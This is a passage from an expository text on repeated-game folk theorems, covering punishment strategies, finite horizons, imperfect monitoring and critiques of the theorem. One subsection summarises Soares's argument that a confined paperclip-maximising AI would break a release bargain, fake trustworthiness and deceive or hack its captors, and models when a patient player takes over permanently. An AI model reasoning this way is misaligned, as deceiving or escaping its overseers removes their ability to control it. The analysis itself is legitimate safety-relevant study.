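The same method makes Colin's threat credible. Suppose δ is 0.95. If Rowena chooses the greedy split, she keeps choosing it for the next thirteen rounds while Colin punishes her, and both get 0. They then return to the even split. Rowena loses about 92 in discounted terms over the thirteen rounds, slightly more than the 90 she gained. Colin could get 1 by accepting during the punishment, but the thirteen rounds would then start again. Even if he accepted in the first round, he would lose about 5 from the delay. He therefore prefers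 to finish the punishment, assuming the two do not agree to forgive each other and start afresh.

Threats of punishment can also enforce agreements that leave the players worse off. In one of Osborne's examples, the only equilibrium of the stage game gives each player a payoff of 4, yet the threat of a two-round mutual punishment can keep both at 2 in every round if δ is at least about 0.71. Neither player deviates because doing so would lead to two rounds with a payoff of 0.

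### Rewarding the punishers

With three or more players, there may be no combination of actions that holds everyone to their minmax payoff at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore punish only the deviator and reward the others afterwards. To simplify the description, set everyone's minmax payoff to 0. For the agreed payoffs v, choose slightly lower payoffs v′ that are still above 0, and a small reward ε. The strategies have three phases:

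1. The players follow the agreement. If player j alone deviates, they go to phase 2 against j.
2. The others hold j to 0 for T rounds. If someone else, k, deviates during this time, they start phase 2 against k instead.
3. From then on, they play an outcome that gives j only v′_j and gives every other player i the larger amount v′_i + ε. If anyone deviates, they start phase 2 against that player.

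If several players deviate at once, the others can ignore it, because an equilibrium only has to deter players from deviating alone.

A player who breaks the agreement gains once, gets at most 0 for T rounds, and then receives v′_j instead of v_j forever. During phase 2, the target is already playing its best reply, so resisting only prolongs the punishment. The punishers' payoffs may be very low in phase 2, but it lasts at most T rounds. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and permanently loses the reward ε. If δ is close enough to 1, any permanent loss outweighs a temporary one.

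Phase 3 determines how long the punishment must be. The original deviator, who now receives only v′_j, must not want to deviate again. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, writes the condition as

$$(\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^T)\,v'_j\;>\;M-v'_j$$

where M is the most that any player can get in one round. One can choose T first and then find a δ high enough for all the other conditions.

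Suppose the agreement gives everyone a payoff of 3, v′ is 2 for everyone, M is 10, and a punisher can lose as much as 5 a round while punishing someone. Then T = 5 is long enough. If ε is 0.5, the strategies work when δ is about 0.986 or more, a limit set by the need to keep punishers willing to punish. If ε is 0.05, δ has to be about 0.9985. The theorem guarantees that some δ below 1 is enough, but it can be much closer to 1 than the 1/2 needed for cooperation in the dilemma.

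### Players who cannot be rewarded separately

Phase 3 has to give more to the punishers without giving more to the player they punished. To guarantee this is possible, Fudenberg and Maskin assume *full dimensionality*, which means that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid body rather than a flat sheet or a line. Near any point inside such a body, one can raise some players' payoffs without changing the others'.

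Their game in which three players all get 1 if their choices match fails this condition because the feasible set is a line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Two players who hold the third to 0 also get 0, and any later reward for them would reward the third player equally. Punishing all three at once does not work either, since one of them can always secure at least 1/4 in the current round, which is why the floor in that game is 1/4.

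Full dimensionality is a stronger condition than the proof needs. If three players divide a fixed sum in every round, the feasible set is flat, so full dimensionality fails, but the players can still punish one another by changing the shares. Abreu and colleagues require only that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Under this condition, each player can be assigned a plan that everyone follows after that player has been punished, and every player does worse under their own plan than under anyone else's. Each player would therefore rather help punish someone else than become the target.

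Whether AI agents meet the condition depends on their goals, not on whether they run the same code. If two copies of a system serve different users and each cares only about its own user's results, they have different payoffs and can punish each other as any other players can. Copies that share one objective have equivalent payoffs, even if they measure success on different scales.

Suppose that only copy B can shut down copy A's work. By the usual definition, A's minmax payoff is what it would get after a shutdown. But if the copies share one objective, a shutdown lowers B's payoff exactly as much as A's, and any later outcome that compensated B would compensate A too. Wen's effective minmax accounts for this. Since B can always choose not to shut A down, the lowest payoff either copy can be held to is the one they get without a shutdown. A third party dealing with the copies therefore can't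 rely on B's threat to hold A to an agreement. It needs penalties it can impose itself, or copies with different objectives.

Copies that share an objective don't need threats to sustain the best outcome by that objective, because none of them can gain by deviating from it. But they can still fail to coordinate on it. If the three players in Fudenberg and Maskin's game all toss coins, their choices match only a quarter of the time, and no player can raise those odds by changing strategy alone.

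The condition of Abreu and colleagues has an exception. The full theorem may still apply to players with equivalent payoffs if they can all be held down at the same time, which is always possible with two players. For example, two copies that each get 1 when both work and 0 otherwise can both stay idle forever, since neither gains by working alone.

### Agreements with a known end date

Backward induction from a known last round removes all cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only because the game's one equilibrium already holds both players to their minmax payoffs. Neither player can threaten the other with anything worse.

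Osborne describes a four-round game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round, the only stage-game equilibrium gives each 2, and each player can hold the other to 1. The players can plan to cooperate for two rounds and then play the equilibrium for two, for a total of 10 each. If one deviates, the other holds them to 1 in every remaining round. A player who deviates in the first round gets at most 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, and one who deviates in the second gets at most 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9. The plan is a Nash equilibrium, but its threats are not credible because neither player would carry out a punishment in the last round that is not part of a stage-game equilibrium. Backward induction then rules out punishment in the earlier rounds too.

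Credible threats become possible if the stage game has several equilibria. Osborne starts with a dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, betraying a cooperator gives the betrayer 4, and mutual defection gives each player 1. He then adds a third action that gives each player 1/2 if both choose it and 0 if only one does. This creates a second equilibrium, worse than mutual defection. The players can now agree to cooperate until the last three rounds and then defect. If someone betrays the other before then, both switch to the worse equilibrium for the rest of the game. From the last cooperative round onward, complying gives a player 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, while betrayal gives 4 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5.5. As the game gets longer, the average payoff per round approaches 3. The third action makes this cooperation possible even though the players never use it unless someone deviates.

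Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved the general result for long games in which each player has two different equilibrium payoffs. The players reserve a fixed number of rounds at the end and use them to cycle through each player's best equilibrium. If someone deviates shortly before or during this period, they play the deviator's worst equilibrium instead. Earlier in the game, they can use the same punishments as in an infinite game. The reserved period does not grow with the length of the game, so its effect on the average payoff becomes negligible as the game gets longer.

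Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that threats can work against every player even if only one has two equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. In his example, player 3 gets 2 in one stage-game equilibrium and 3 in another, while players 1 and 2 get 2 in both. The threat of ending with the worse equilibrium can make player 3 willing to choose an unattractive action for several rounds beforehand. During those rounds, player 2 gets only 1 when players 1 and 2 each respond as well as they can, so player 2 also has something to lose. Players 2 and 3 can then put pressure on player 1. Without discounting, the game must last at least 5 rounds for player 2 to have more than one possible equilibrium payoff, and at least 19 for player 1.

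If no such chain reaches a player, that player gets the stage-game equilibrium payoff in every subgame perfect equilibrium, however long the game is. Demeze-Jouatsa later gave a counterexample showing that the strategies in Smith's proof are not always subgame perfect, along with a new proof that Smith's result is correct.

Even players in an ordinary dilemma can create a threat for the end of the game. Benoît and Krishna suggest that two players each put a small sum into a common fund at the start. In their example, the fund grows with interest to 6 by the end. Each player then names a way to divide it, and they receive the money only if they name the same division. Any division can be an equilibrium, including one that gives everything to one player, so a player who has defected can expect to get nothing. If the game is long enough and δ is high enough, this fund can sustain any feasible,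 individually rational payoff.

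## What the theorem does not say

The folk theorem shows that certain equilibria exist when players are patient enough. People often cite it for stronger claims about what players will do, what they should do, or why they acted as they did. Simple games are enough to test most of these claims.

### Repetition, intelligence and cooperation

People often claim that repetition makes players cooperate. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) says the folk theorem shows that repeated interactions "induce agents to consider the possibility of retaliation" and therefore to support a cooperative equilibrium. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) writes that players who do not know when the game will end have an incentive and an opportunity to develop cooperation.

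Whether a patient player has an incentive to cooperate depends on what the other player is doing. A patient player does best by cooperating with someone who follows grim trigger, but by defecting against someone who always defects. Patience therefore adds cooperative equilibria without removing the one in which both players always defect. The theorem does not describe how players would move from one equilibrium to another.

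The theorem doesn't show that rational or very intelligent agents will cooperate. Its players already calculate perfectly, and such a player will still defect if it expects the others to defect. More intelligence might help real agents find a good agreement or check that others are keeping it, but it might also help them cheat without being caught. The theorem doesn't settle which effect is larger.

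The same limits apply to a recent version for language models. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) considers models that each guide many clients, who meet at random and play games with one another. For any feasible payoffs strictly above the minmax level, sufficiently patient models have strategies that come arbitrarily close to those payoffs and leave each model almost nothing to gain by deviating. Those payoffs can be poor as well as good. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language models tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds, but that result comes from experiments with particular models and prompts.

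### Tit for tat

Tit for tat became famous through a tournament. Axelrod invited social scientists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit for tat did best of the 63 strategies. He then simulated evolution by making successful strategies more numerous in each generation, and tit for tat ended up the most common. The game theorist Ken Binmore, in a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, describes the "tit-for-tat bubble" that followed. One popular science book claimed that, as far as anyone knew, no other strategy could resist every invader.

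The folk theorem doesn't show that players should use tit for tat or any other particular strategy. Its proofs use whatever strategies are easiest to check, and tit for tat would be a poor choice for them because in the standard dilemma it is subgame perfect only when δ is exactly 1/2. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, points out that the theorem allows a wide range of actions and payoffs in equilibrium, but this doesn't mean that every strategy can be part of one.

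The simulations also supported tit for tat less strongly than its reputation suggests. When Linster repeated them, a mixture of strategies survived, and tit for tat made up only a little more than a sixth of the population. When he varied the starting proportions, it was the most common survivor only about a quarter of the time. When he started instead with all 26 strategies that need at most two internal states, the unforgiving grim trigger often grew to more than half the population. In Probst's much longer simulations, strategies like tit for tat succeeded early, but strategies that begin by trying to exploit the other player won in the end.

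The simplest of these is *tat for tit*, which defects until the other player defects, then cooperates until the other player defects again. Two players who use it defect once and then cooperate forever. But in the standard dilemma, a tat-for-tit player and a tit-for-tat player fall into a three-round cycle in which each averages only 4/3. Two strategies that can each sustain cooperation with a copy of themselves can therefore do badly against each other.

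Binmore adds that the injured party doesn't have to be the one who retaliates. In his example, three players are alive at any time, and two of them meet in each round while the third watches. A newcomer has reason to cooperate from the start because a player who cheats will be punished by whoever meets them next. A player using tit for tat reacts only to what the other player did to them, so the strategy leaves out this kind of enforcement.

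### How much can happen in equilibrium

Economists have sometimes summarised the theorem as "anything goes". *Economic game theory's "folk theorem" is not empirically relevant* quotes Franklin Fisher's version from 1989, which he admitted was crude: "anything that one might imagine as sensible can turn out to be the answer". Daniel Davies, quoted on the political science site Good Authority, went further and said there is a game-theoretic rationale for practically anything.

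It is an exaggeration to say that the folk theorem makes every average payoff and every strategy possible in equilibrium. In the standard dilemma, the minmax limit rules out half of the feasible payoff region. Two players who cooperate unconditionally are not in equilibrium, but two who follow grim trigger can be, even though an observer would see the same moves in both cases.

The slogan is much closer to the truth for behaviour over a limited period. Rasmusen proves that any finite sequence of actions can begin a subgame perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and suitable punishments are available. The sequence can include rounds in which a player gets less than their minmax payoff, because later rounds can make up for the loss.

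Suppose only the first player defects for ten rounds, then both cooperate forever, with grim trigger as the threat. The second player gets 0 for ten rounds and 2 in every round after that, which averages 2δ¹⁰. Defecting from the start would give the second player 1 in every round, so accepting the ten bad rounds is worthwhile if 2δ¹⁰ is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.933. A hundred bad rounds would require a δ of at least about 0.993. Someone who watched only the bad rounds would see only exploitation, even though both players' long-run averages approach 2 as δ approaches 1.

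### The temperature game

In 2023, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor used a game to show how bad an equilibrium can be. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. In every round, the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of their dials, and each prisoner's payoff is minus that temperature. The heat cannot kill them. A prisoner who turns down their own dial always lowers the temperature slightly, so in a single round everyone should choose 30.

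Suppose the players all expect one another to follow this plan. Everyone chooses 99. If anyone chooses less than the plan requires, everyone chooses 100 in the next round and then returns to 99. The rule also applies during a punishment round, so if anyone chooses less than 100 then, another punishment round follows. The table shows what happens if one player chooses 30 once and then follows the plan again.

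| Round | Planned temperature | Temperature if one player chooses 30 | Gain now | Loss in the next round | δ needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99 | 98.31 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Punishment | 100 | 99.30 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |

By the one-shot deviation principle, the plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 0.70. The players have identical payoffs, so the general condition of Abreu and colleagues fails, but they can all punish one another as harshly as possible at the same time. If everyone else chooses 100, the best any player can do is choose 30 and get 99.3 degrees. Players who are patient enough can therefore sustain any temperature from 30 up to just below 99.3.

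Many readers couldn't see why anyone would punish a person who had made the place cooler. A player chooses 100 in a punishment round out of self-interest, not anger, because choosing 30 would lower the temperature by 0.70 degrees now but raise it by a full degree in the next round. This reasoning depends on expecting everyone else to follow the plan, and nothing in the game explains why players would come to expect that. Equilibrium means only that players who already have these expectations cannot gain by deviating alone.

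Another reader objected that the punishers do worse than their minmax payoff. They do during the punishment round, when they get 100 degrees instead of 99.3, but the minmax limit applies to the average from that round onward. That average is 100 − δ degrees, which is no worse than 99.3 exactly when δ is at least 0.70, the same threshold as before.

Some readers also said that the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. The objection is true of a simplified version in *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, in which everyone chooses 100 forever after a deviation. Once the punishment has begun, a player who chooses 30 lowers the temperature by 0.70 degrees in every round and brings no further punishment, so nobody has a reason to carry out the threat. The simplified version is still a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.697. A deviator gains 0.69 degrees once and then, by choosing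 30 forever, suffers 99.3 degrees instead of 99. Taylor's punishment works because it ends, so players have something to lose by refusing to take part.

A stronger objection is that players can deviate together. If two players choose 30 forever, the worst the other 98 can do to them is choose 100, which makes the temperature 98.6. Both defectors are better off than at 99, whatever their δ. The equilibrium therefore fails the stricter test from Aumann's 1959 paper, which considers deviations by groups, although everyone choosing 30 passes it.

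The two players needn't agree in advance. Suppose Alice keeps choosing 30. A Nash equilibrium requires Bob's strategy to be best if Alice sticks to the plan. But if Bob concludes that she will never return to it, he expects permanent punishment anyway, and joining her makes each round 0.70 degrees cooler. At δ = 0.9, Alice benefits overall even if she spends ten rounds at 99.3 degrees before he joins her. Taylor's dialogue acknowledges that players might learn from a deviation in this way and treats it as a limitation of Nash equilibrium.

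*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* shows that a slightly milder bad equilibrium can make such an escape much harder. Suppose the plan starts at 89 degrees, and each player who deviates adds one degree to the next round's target, up to a maximum of 100. If two players choose 30 forever, the others choose 91, and the temperature rises from 89 to 89.78. A group would need at least 16 members to bring it below 89. The plan is still subgame perfect for δ of at least 0.70.

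The original plan can also decay gradually. As long as nobody deviates, a player who always chooses 99 and would never punish does as well as one who would, so such players could become more common. At δ = 0.9, 23 of them are enough to make it worthwhile for another player to switch to 30 for good. Occasional accidents would discourage this drift, because refusing to punish after one saves 0.01 degrees but brings another round at 100. Good equilibria have the same weakness, and mistakes can help there too. According to *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, players who tolerate no defection can drive out defectors, but they can't keep out more tolerant cooperators, who leave the group open to exploitation.

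One reader simulated learners that could choose 30, choose 100, choose at random or follow the bad plan. In all ten runs, every learner was choosing 30 within 10,000 steps. This suggests that learners who start with random strategies, as these did, wouldn't find the bad equilibrium by themselves. The simulation didn't test whether they would leave it if they all started there.

The plan also requires the players to notice when a single dial has moved. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that if signals reveal very little about any one player, equilibrium play must be close to a stage-game equilibrium in every round. How much this result would rule out here depends on how close play has to be, since no player can ever gain more than 0.70 degrees by deviating.

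### Whether threats only make things worse

A character in Taylor's dialogue generalizes from the game, concluding that options to punish lower the minmax payoff and so make more bad equilibria possible without adding good ones.

For very patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, this is largely right. They could already sustain mutual cooperation without the option to harm. Adding that option makes more outcomes sustainable, but each added outcome gives at least one player no more than the old floor of 1.

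The option to harm each other can make cooperation possible for less patient players. In the standard dilemma, no threat can sustain steady cooperation if δ is below 1/2, because grim trigger already holds a defector to the minmax payoff. Suppose the players can also harm each other, and they punish any deviation with one round of mutual harm, at −4 each, before returning to cooperation. A player who defects gains 1 and loses 6 in the next round. A player who refuses to take part in the mutual harm gains 2 but also loses 6 in the next round, because the punishment is repeated. The plan works if δ is at least 1/3, so players with δ between 1/3 and 1/2 can sustain steady cooperation only if they are able to harm each other.

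The claim fails for patient players in some other games. Colin's threat to punish Rowena makes the even split possible. That split gives him ten times as much as the greedy one, although their combined payoff is lower. In Osborne's game with a known last round, the harmful third action also makes cooperation possible. So whether a punishment option does more good than harm depends on how patient the players are, what they could achieve without it, and which of the possible equilibria they end up in.

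### Explaining an outcome afterwards

The folk theorem does not by itself explain why people cooperate. *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006) applies it to an experiment with the Orma, an East African people. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger asked them to play a one-off game in which they could contribute money to a common pool. They gave generously, although nobody could punish them for keeping the money. Her research assistants had immediately recognised the game as *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for projects such as schools, in which villagers strictly enforce contributions. Binmore argues that the players brought a habit from that repeated game into the experiment.

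This explanation relies on more than the theorem, because Ensminger had identified a real repeated game and a real system of enforcement. It also implies that people who play the laboratory game repeatedly with new partners should learn that it has no punishment and stop contributing. Binmore cites two surveys of such experiments, mostly in Western societies, in which about 90 per cent of subjects ended up giving nothing. He had no comparable data for the Orma, who probably played only once.

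Without evidence of this kind, the theorem shows only that cooperation could have been an equilibrium. A Good Authority discussion of Gary Miller's book *Managerial Dilemmas* makes a similar point about companies. On this reading, Miller uses the theorem to persuade economists to look beyond pay schemes to the social side of management, rather than to explain why employees cooperate.

*Economic game theory's "folk theorem" is not empirically relevant* argues that a game theorist can respond to any finding about repeated games by saying that the theorem allowed for it. The post concludes that the theorem has nothing to offer the study of human behaviour, since no finding could prove it false. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014), which proposes another way to predict cooperation, says more cautiously that the theorem has "very little predictive power".

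An experiment can contradict a model that uses the theorem, though it cannot falsify the theorem itself. Suppose experimenters run the standard dilemma and end the game with probability 0.6 after each round, so that δ is at most 0.4. If the table captures everything the players care about, steady mutual cooperation would be inconsistent with equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, both steady cooperation and steady defection would be consistent with equilibrium, so the model becomes less informative as the players become more patient. A defender of the model could also explain cooperation in the first case by saying that the players cared about each other and were therefore playing a different game, so a convincing test would have to measure their preferences separately.

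In *Can game theory be saved?*, Menezes and Quiggin (2007) argue that the problem extends beyond repeated games, since a theorist can usually choose a game that makes the observed outcome an equilibrium. In one example, two candidates compete for an election prize worth 1. In equilibrium, each spends 1/4 if they choose how much to spend, 1/6 if they choose how much influence to buy, and 1/2 if they compete on the price they pay for influence. The basic description of the contest fits all three models, so it doesn't show which is correct.

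Menezes and Quiggin quote the economist Michael Mandel, who remarked that if the Cuban Missile Crisis had destroyed the world, game theorists could have called that outcome just as rational as the one that occurred. They also report Tyler Cowen's reply that the world itself may be close to indeterminate, in which case a theory with many equilibria would describe it accurately. Even if Cowen is right, that doesn't justify picking the equilibrium after seeing the result. Rasmusen therefore asks modellers to show that their preferred equilibrium exists and to explain why it is more plausible than the others.

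Because they allow so many equilibria, folk theorems give little guidance about what will happen in real interactions or what should happen, as Critch (2022) writes in *«Boundaries», Part 1*. Theories of bargaining can pick out a single agreement, but they usually start from what each side would get if negotiations failed. Critch points out that this fallback is not always fixed. For example, if someone makes a serious threat during a business negotiation, the other party might call the police instead of going home.

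A fallback is reliable only if something protects it, such as a locked door, a firewall or a national border. In the dilemma with the option to harm, a barrier that blocked harm would raise each player's minmax payoff from −2 back to 1. This would rule out many bad equilibria, but the players would still have to choose among the rest.

### When one side can end the game

The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares criticises the hope that a powerful AI with goals unrelated to human welfare might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. This hope draws on *logical decision theory*, in which agents consider that others may accurately predict their choices and act on those predictions. Two such agents can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma if each would defect against a defector.

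Soares replies that these agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. Such an agent would ordinarily defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the word on the rock doesn't depend on what the agent chooses.

He applies this to a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. Humans have locked it up and offer to release it in return for half of the resources it will later control. Once free, it can make twice as many paperclips by breaking the bargain. Keeping the bargain makes sense for the AI only if the humans would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. Suppose they cannot read its intentions, but release it because they think there is a 50 per cent chance of getting their half. They would have released an AI that planned to break the bargain just as readily, so the AI loses nothing by breaking it.

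The AI would have some reason to make its intentions easy to verify, but more reason to make them merely look trustworthy. Soares adds that people who understood the AI well enough to tell the difference could probably build one that wanted to help them in the first place. He expects the AI to deceive or hack its captors rather than bargain with them, though he doesn't claim that a bargain is impossible. He also thinks it would probably refuse them even a single star system, although that is far less than half of everything.

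Repetition doesn't remove this difficulty if one side can end the game, because a threat works only if the other player will still be able to carry it out. Suppose that in the standard dilemma the stronger player can take over permanently, receiving −10 in the round of the takeover and 3 in every later round, while the weaker player gets 0 forever. Steady cooperation gives the stronger player 2 per round, while a takeover gives a discounted average of −10(1 − δ) + 3δ. The takeover is better if δ is above 12/13, or about 0.923, so a player with δ = 0.9 would keep cooperating and one with δ = 0.95 would take over. Patience normally supports cooperation because the losses from betrayal come later, but here it favors a takeover because the gains come later.

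The usual folk theorem doesn't cover this game, because the same stage game no longer recurs after a takeover. Each player must still get at least the payoff it can secure for itself. A very patient stronger player can now secure close to 3, more than it could get by sharing the benefits of cooperation, while the weaker player can secure nothing.

If the weaker player does something the stronger one can't replace, a takeover may be unattractive. Suppose it would bring the stronger player only 1.5 per round instead of 3. Steady cooperation at 2 each is then possible again, but so are very unequal arrangements. The stronger player still prefers 1.5 to the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so it can credibly threaten to take over if the weaker player stops cooperating. Under that threat, a patient weaker player might accept an average only slightly above 0, although in the ordinary dilemma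 it could insist on 1.

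## What players must be able to observe

The strategies described so far rely on perfect monitoring, meaning that after every round each player knows exactly what the others did. Real players often know less. A firm may see market prices but not its rivals' sales. Game theorists call monitoring *public* if all players receive the same signal about past actions, even a noisy one, and *private* if each player receives a separate signal. Noise in a public signal reduces the gains from cooperation. Private signals cause a more basic problem, because the players may disagree about whether anyone defected.

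### A public signal that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the players in the standard dilemma cannot see each other's actions. After each round, both see a signal that reads either "cooperation" or "defection". If both cooperated, it wrongly reads "defection" 5 per cent of the time. If anyone defected, it reads "defection" 95 per cent of the time. The payoffs in the table are now averages, and the payoff in any one round depends partly on luck. If payoffs were fixed, a player who got 0 would know that the other had defected.

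If the players use grim trigger, they cooperate until the signal first reads "defection" and then defect forever. The average payoff V from this plan satisfies

$$V=(1-\delta)\cdot 2+\delta\,(0.95\,V+0.05\cdot 1)$$

At δ = 0.9 this gives V = 0.245/0.145, or about 1.69, compared with 2 under perfect monitoring. The plan is still an equilibrium, because a player who defects in the first round averages only 1.23. But cooperation ends after 20 rounds on average even if nobody defects.

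Greater patience makes grim trigger worse, because patient players give more weight to the distant future, when a false alarm will almost certainly have ended cooperation. A plan that returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection avoids this:

| δ | Average with permanent punishment | Average with two-round punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.69 | 1.92 |
| 0.99 | 1.17 | 1.91 |
| 0.999 | 1.02 | 1.91 |

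With this signal, one round of punishment is never enough to deter defection, and two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.7.

### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) explains price wars as temporary punishments. In the model, firms in a cartel sell identical products and agree to limit output. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so it can't tell whether a low price is due to overproduction by another firm or weak demand. If the price falls below an agreed trigger, all firms produce at the stage-game equilibrium level for a fixed time and then return to the agreement.

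A firm that slightly exceeds its share earns more now but makes a price war slightly more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit exactly balances the expected loss, so no firm overproduces. The firms therefore know that weak demand is to blame when the price falls. They start the price war anyway, because each firm's output during the war is its best reply to the others' output, and because the firms would have no reason to limit their output the rest of the time if low prices had no consequences.

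In this model, price wars help keep a cartel together. Economists had often taken them as a sign that a cartel was collapsing, and some had argued that governments therefore had little need to intervene. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted the model well, and Porter's estimates imply roughly one ten-week price war a year. The laboratory study *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* found that better monitoring helped subjects collude, but that permanent price wars described their behaviour better than temporary ones.

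### Telling deviations apart

In the noisy dilemma, even the best temporary punishment lowers the payoffs of players who never defect. Defecting gains a player 1 and raises the chance of a "defection" reading by 90 percentage points, so to deter it, the punishment must reduce the player's later payoffs by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Players who never defect are still punished after 5 per cent of rounds, which lowers each player's payoff by about 0.056 per round, so they cannot both average more than about 1.94, however patient they are.

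The waste arises because the signal does not show who defected, so both players have to lose after a bad reading. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describe a partnership with the same weakness. The chance of a good result depends only on how many partners work, so a bad result is equally likely whichever partner shirks.

Now suppose the signal can identify a player. If both cooperate, it reads "all clear" 90 per cent of the time and wrongly identifies each player as a defector 5 per cent of the time. If the row player defects, it identifies the row player 90 per cent of the time and the column player 5 per cent. After a reading that identifies the row player, the players can switch to a plan that is slightly worse for the row player and slightly better for the column player. At δ = 0.99, lowering the row player's average payoff by 0.012 is enough to deter defection, and the column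 player's average payoff can rise by the same amount. False accusations then don't reduce either player's payoff on average, since each player gains from them as often as they lose.

To leave room for these transfers, the players have to aim for payoffs slightly below (2, 2), such as 1.95 each, because at (2, 2) the column player can gain only half of what the row player loses. The transfers also accumulate, and a full proof has to show that the players can always make the next one.

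Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a general theorem of this kind. Their central condition is that, for some combinations of actions, a deviation by one player never gives the public outcomes the same probabilities as a deviation by another. In its exact form, the condition also excludes deviations that shift the probabilities in proportion to one another, so two players with two actions each need at least three possible public outcomes to meet it. When the condition holds, patient players can use credible threats to sustain any feasible, individually rational payoffs, apart from borderline cases.

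The signal does not have to be accurate. Even if defection raises the chance of a bad reading only from 5 to 6 per cent, players can still use the signal if δ is close enough to 1, though it may have to be very close.

### Accuracy, timing and patience

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, measured how patience and accuracy combine. In any Nash equilibrium, for any way in which a player might deviate,

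$$\text{gain from deviating}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times\text{detectability}\times\text{payoff variance}}$$

Each of these quantities is an average over the whole game, weighted by discounting. The payoff variance matters because players can reward or punish one another only if payoffs vary. Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. It is the sum, over all signals, of the squared change in each signal's probability divided by that signal's original probability. A deviation that raises the probability of a bad reading from 5 to 95 per cent has a detectability of about 17, while one that raises it from 5 to 6 per cent has a detectability of about 0.002.

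Suppose the players in the standard dilemma see a separate public reading for each player, with the weaker accuracy. Payoffs lie between 0 and 3, so their variance is at most 2.25. At δ = 0.9, the bound implies that neither player can cooperate in more than about 4 per cent of rounds, weighted by discounting. At δ = 0.99, the limit is about 47 per cent, and at δ = 0.999 the bound no longer rules out steady cooperation. The players may not be able to reach these upper limits.

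The bound holds for both public and private monitoring. When 1 − δ is large compared with detectability, all equilibria are close to what players could do in a single round with some coordination. When 1 − δ is small compared with detectability and monitoring is public, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium.

The timing of information also affects cooperation. With perfect monitoring, shorter rounds have the same effect as greater patience. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) shows that this is not true when signals are noisy. Greater patience, meaning a lower interest rate, still helps cooperation, but when the interest rate is already low, shorter rounds or faster reports make cooperation harder.

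Delay can help in the noisy dilemma. Suppose the players see the original two-valued signals only after every second round, and punish only if both read "defection". A false alarm now has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. A player who defects in one of the two rounds raises the probability of punishment to 4.75 per cent. To deter this, the punishment has to reduce the player's payoff by about 22, which is possible if δ is above about 0.96. The expected loss from false alarms is again about 0.056, but it is now spread over two rounds, so the players can average about 1.97 per round instead of 1.94.

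This works only if the players do not see the first round's signal before they play the second round. If they saw a signal of "cooperation", they would know that no punishment could follow, and both would defect in the second round.

### When each player sees something different

Suppose instead that each player gets a private reading of the other's last action, and each reading has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Grim trigger fails in this setting, however close the monitoring is to perfect. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) explain why in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*.

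Suppose Alice expects Bob to use grim trigger, and her reading after the first round is "defection". Grim trigger starts with cooperation, so she concludes that the reading is wrong. She cooperated, so Bob has most likely read "cooperation" and will cooperate again. At δ = 0.9, Alice can average about 1.8 from then on by continuing to cooperate, but only about 1.2 by starting the punishment. So she ignores the reading, which means Bob can defect in the first round without being punished. The plan is therefore not an equilibrium.

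A public signal avoids this problem. Both players see the same bad reading, and each expects the other to start defecting. Defecting is then the best reply, even if both are sure the reading was wrong.

Hitoshi Matsushima generalised this reasoning. He proved that if the players' signals are independent, the players never randomise, and each player always acts the same way when holding the same beliefs about what the others have observed, then every equilibrium of the repeated game consists of a stage-game equilibrium in every round. In the standard dilemma, this means constant defection. Later theorems recover cooperation by dropping at least one of these conditions.

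One way to coordinate punishment when signals are private is to let them be correlated. If Alice's bad reading makes it likely that Bob has one too, she has reason to expect him to start punishing. George Mailath and Stephen Morris proved a folk theorem for signals that are private but almost public. *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) proves a similar result with strategies that depend only on a limited number of recent rounds, so a disagreement about what happened long ago cannot affect play forever.

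Another way is to let the players randomise at the start. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob has chosen always to defect, and a 90 per cent chance that he is using grim trigger. A bad reading after the first round raises her probability that he always defects to about 92 per cent, because a bad reading is much more likely to come from a real defection than from a 1 per cent error. At δ = 0.9, defecting is then her better choice. Tadashi Sekiguchi, and later V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara, built equilibria of this type. The starting probabilities must make each player indifferent between the two strategies, and the players must then keep updating their beliefs about each other.

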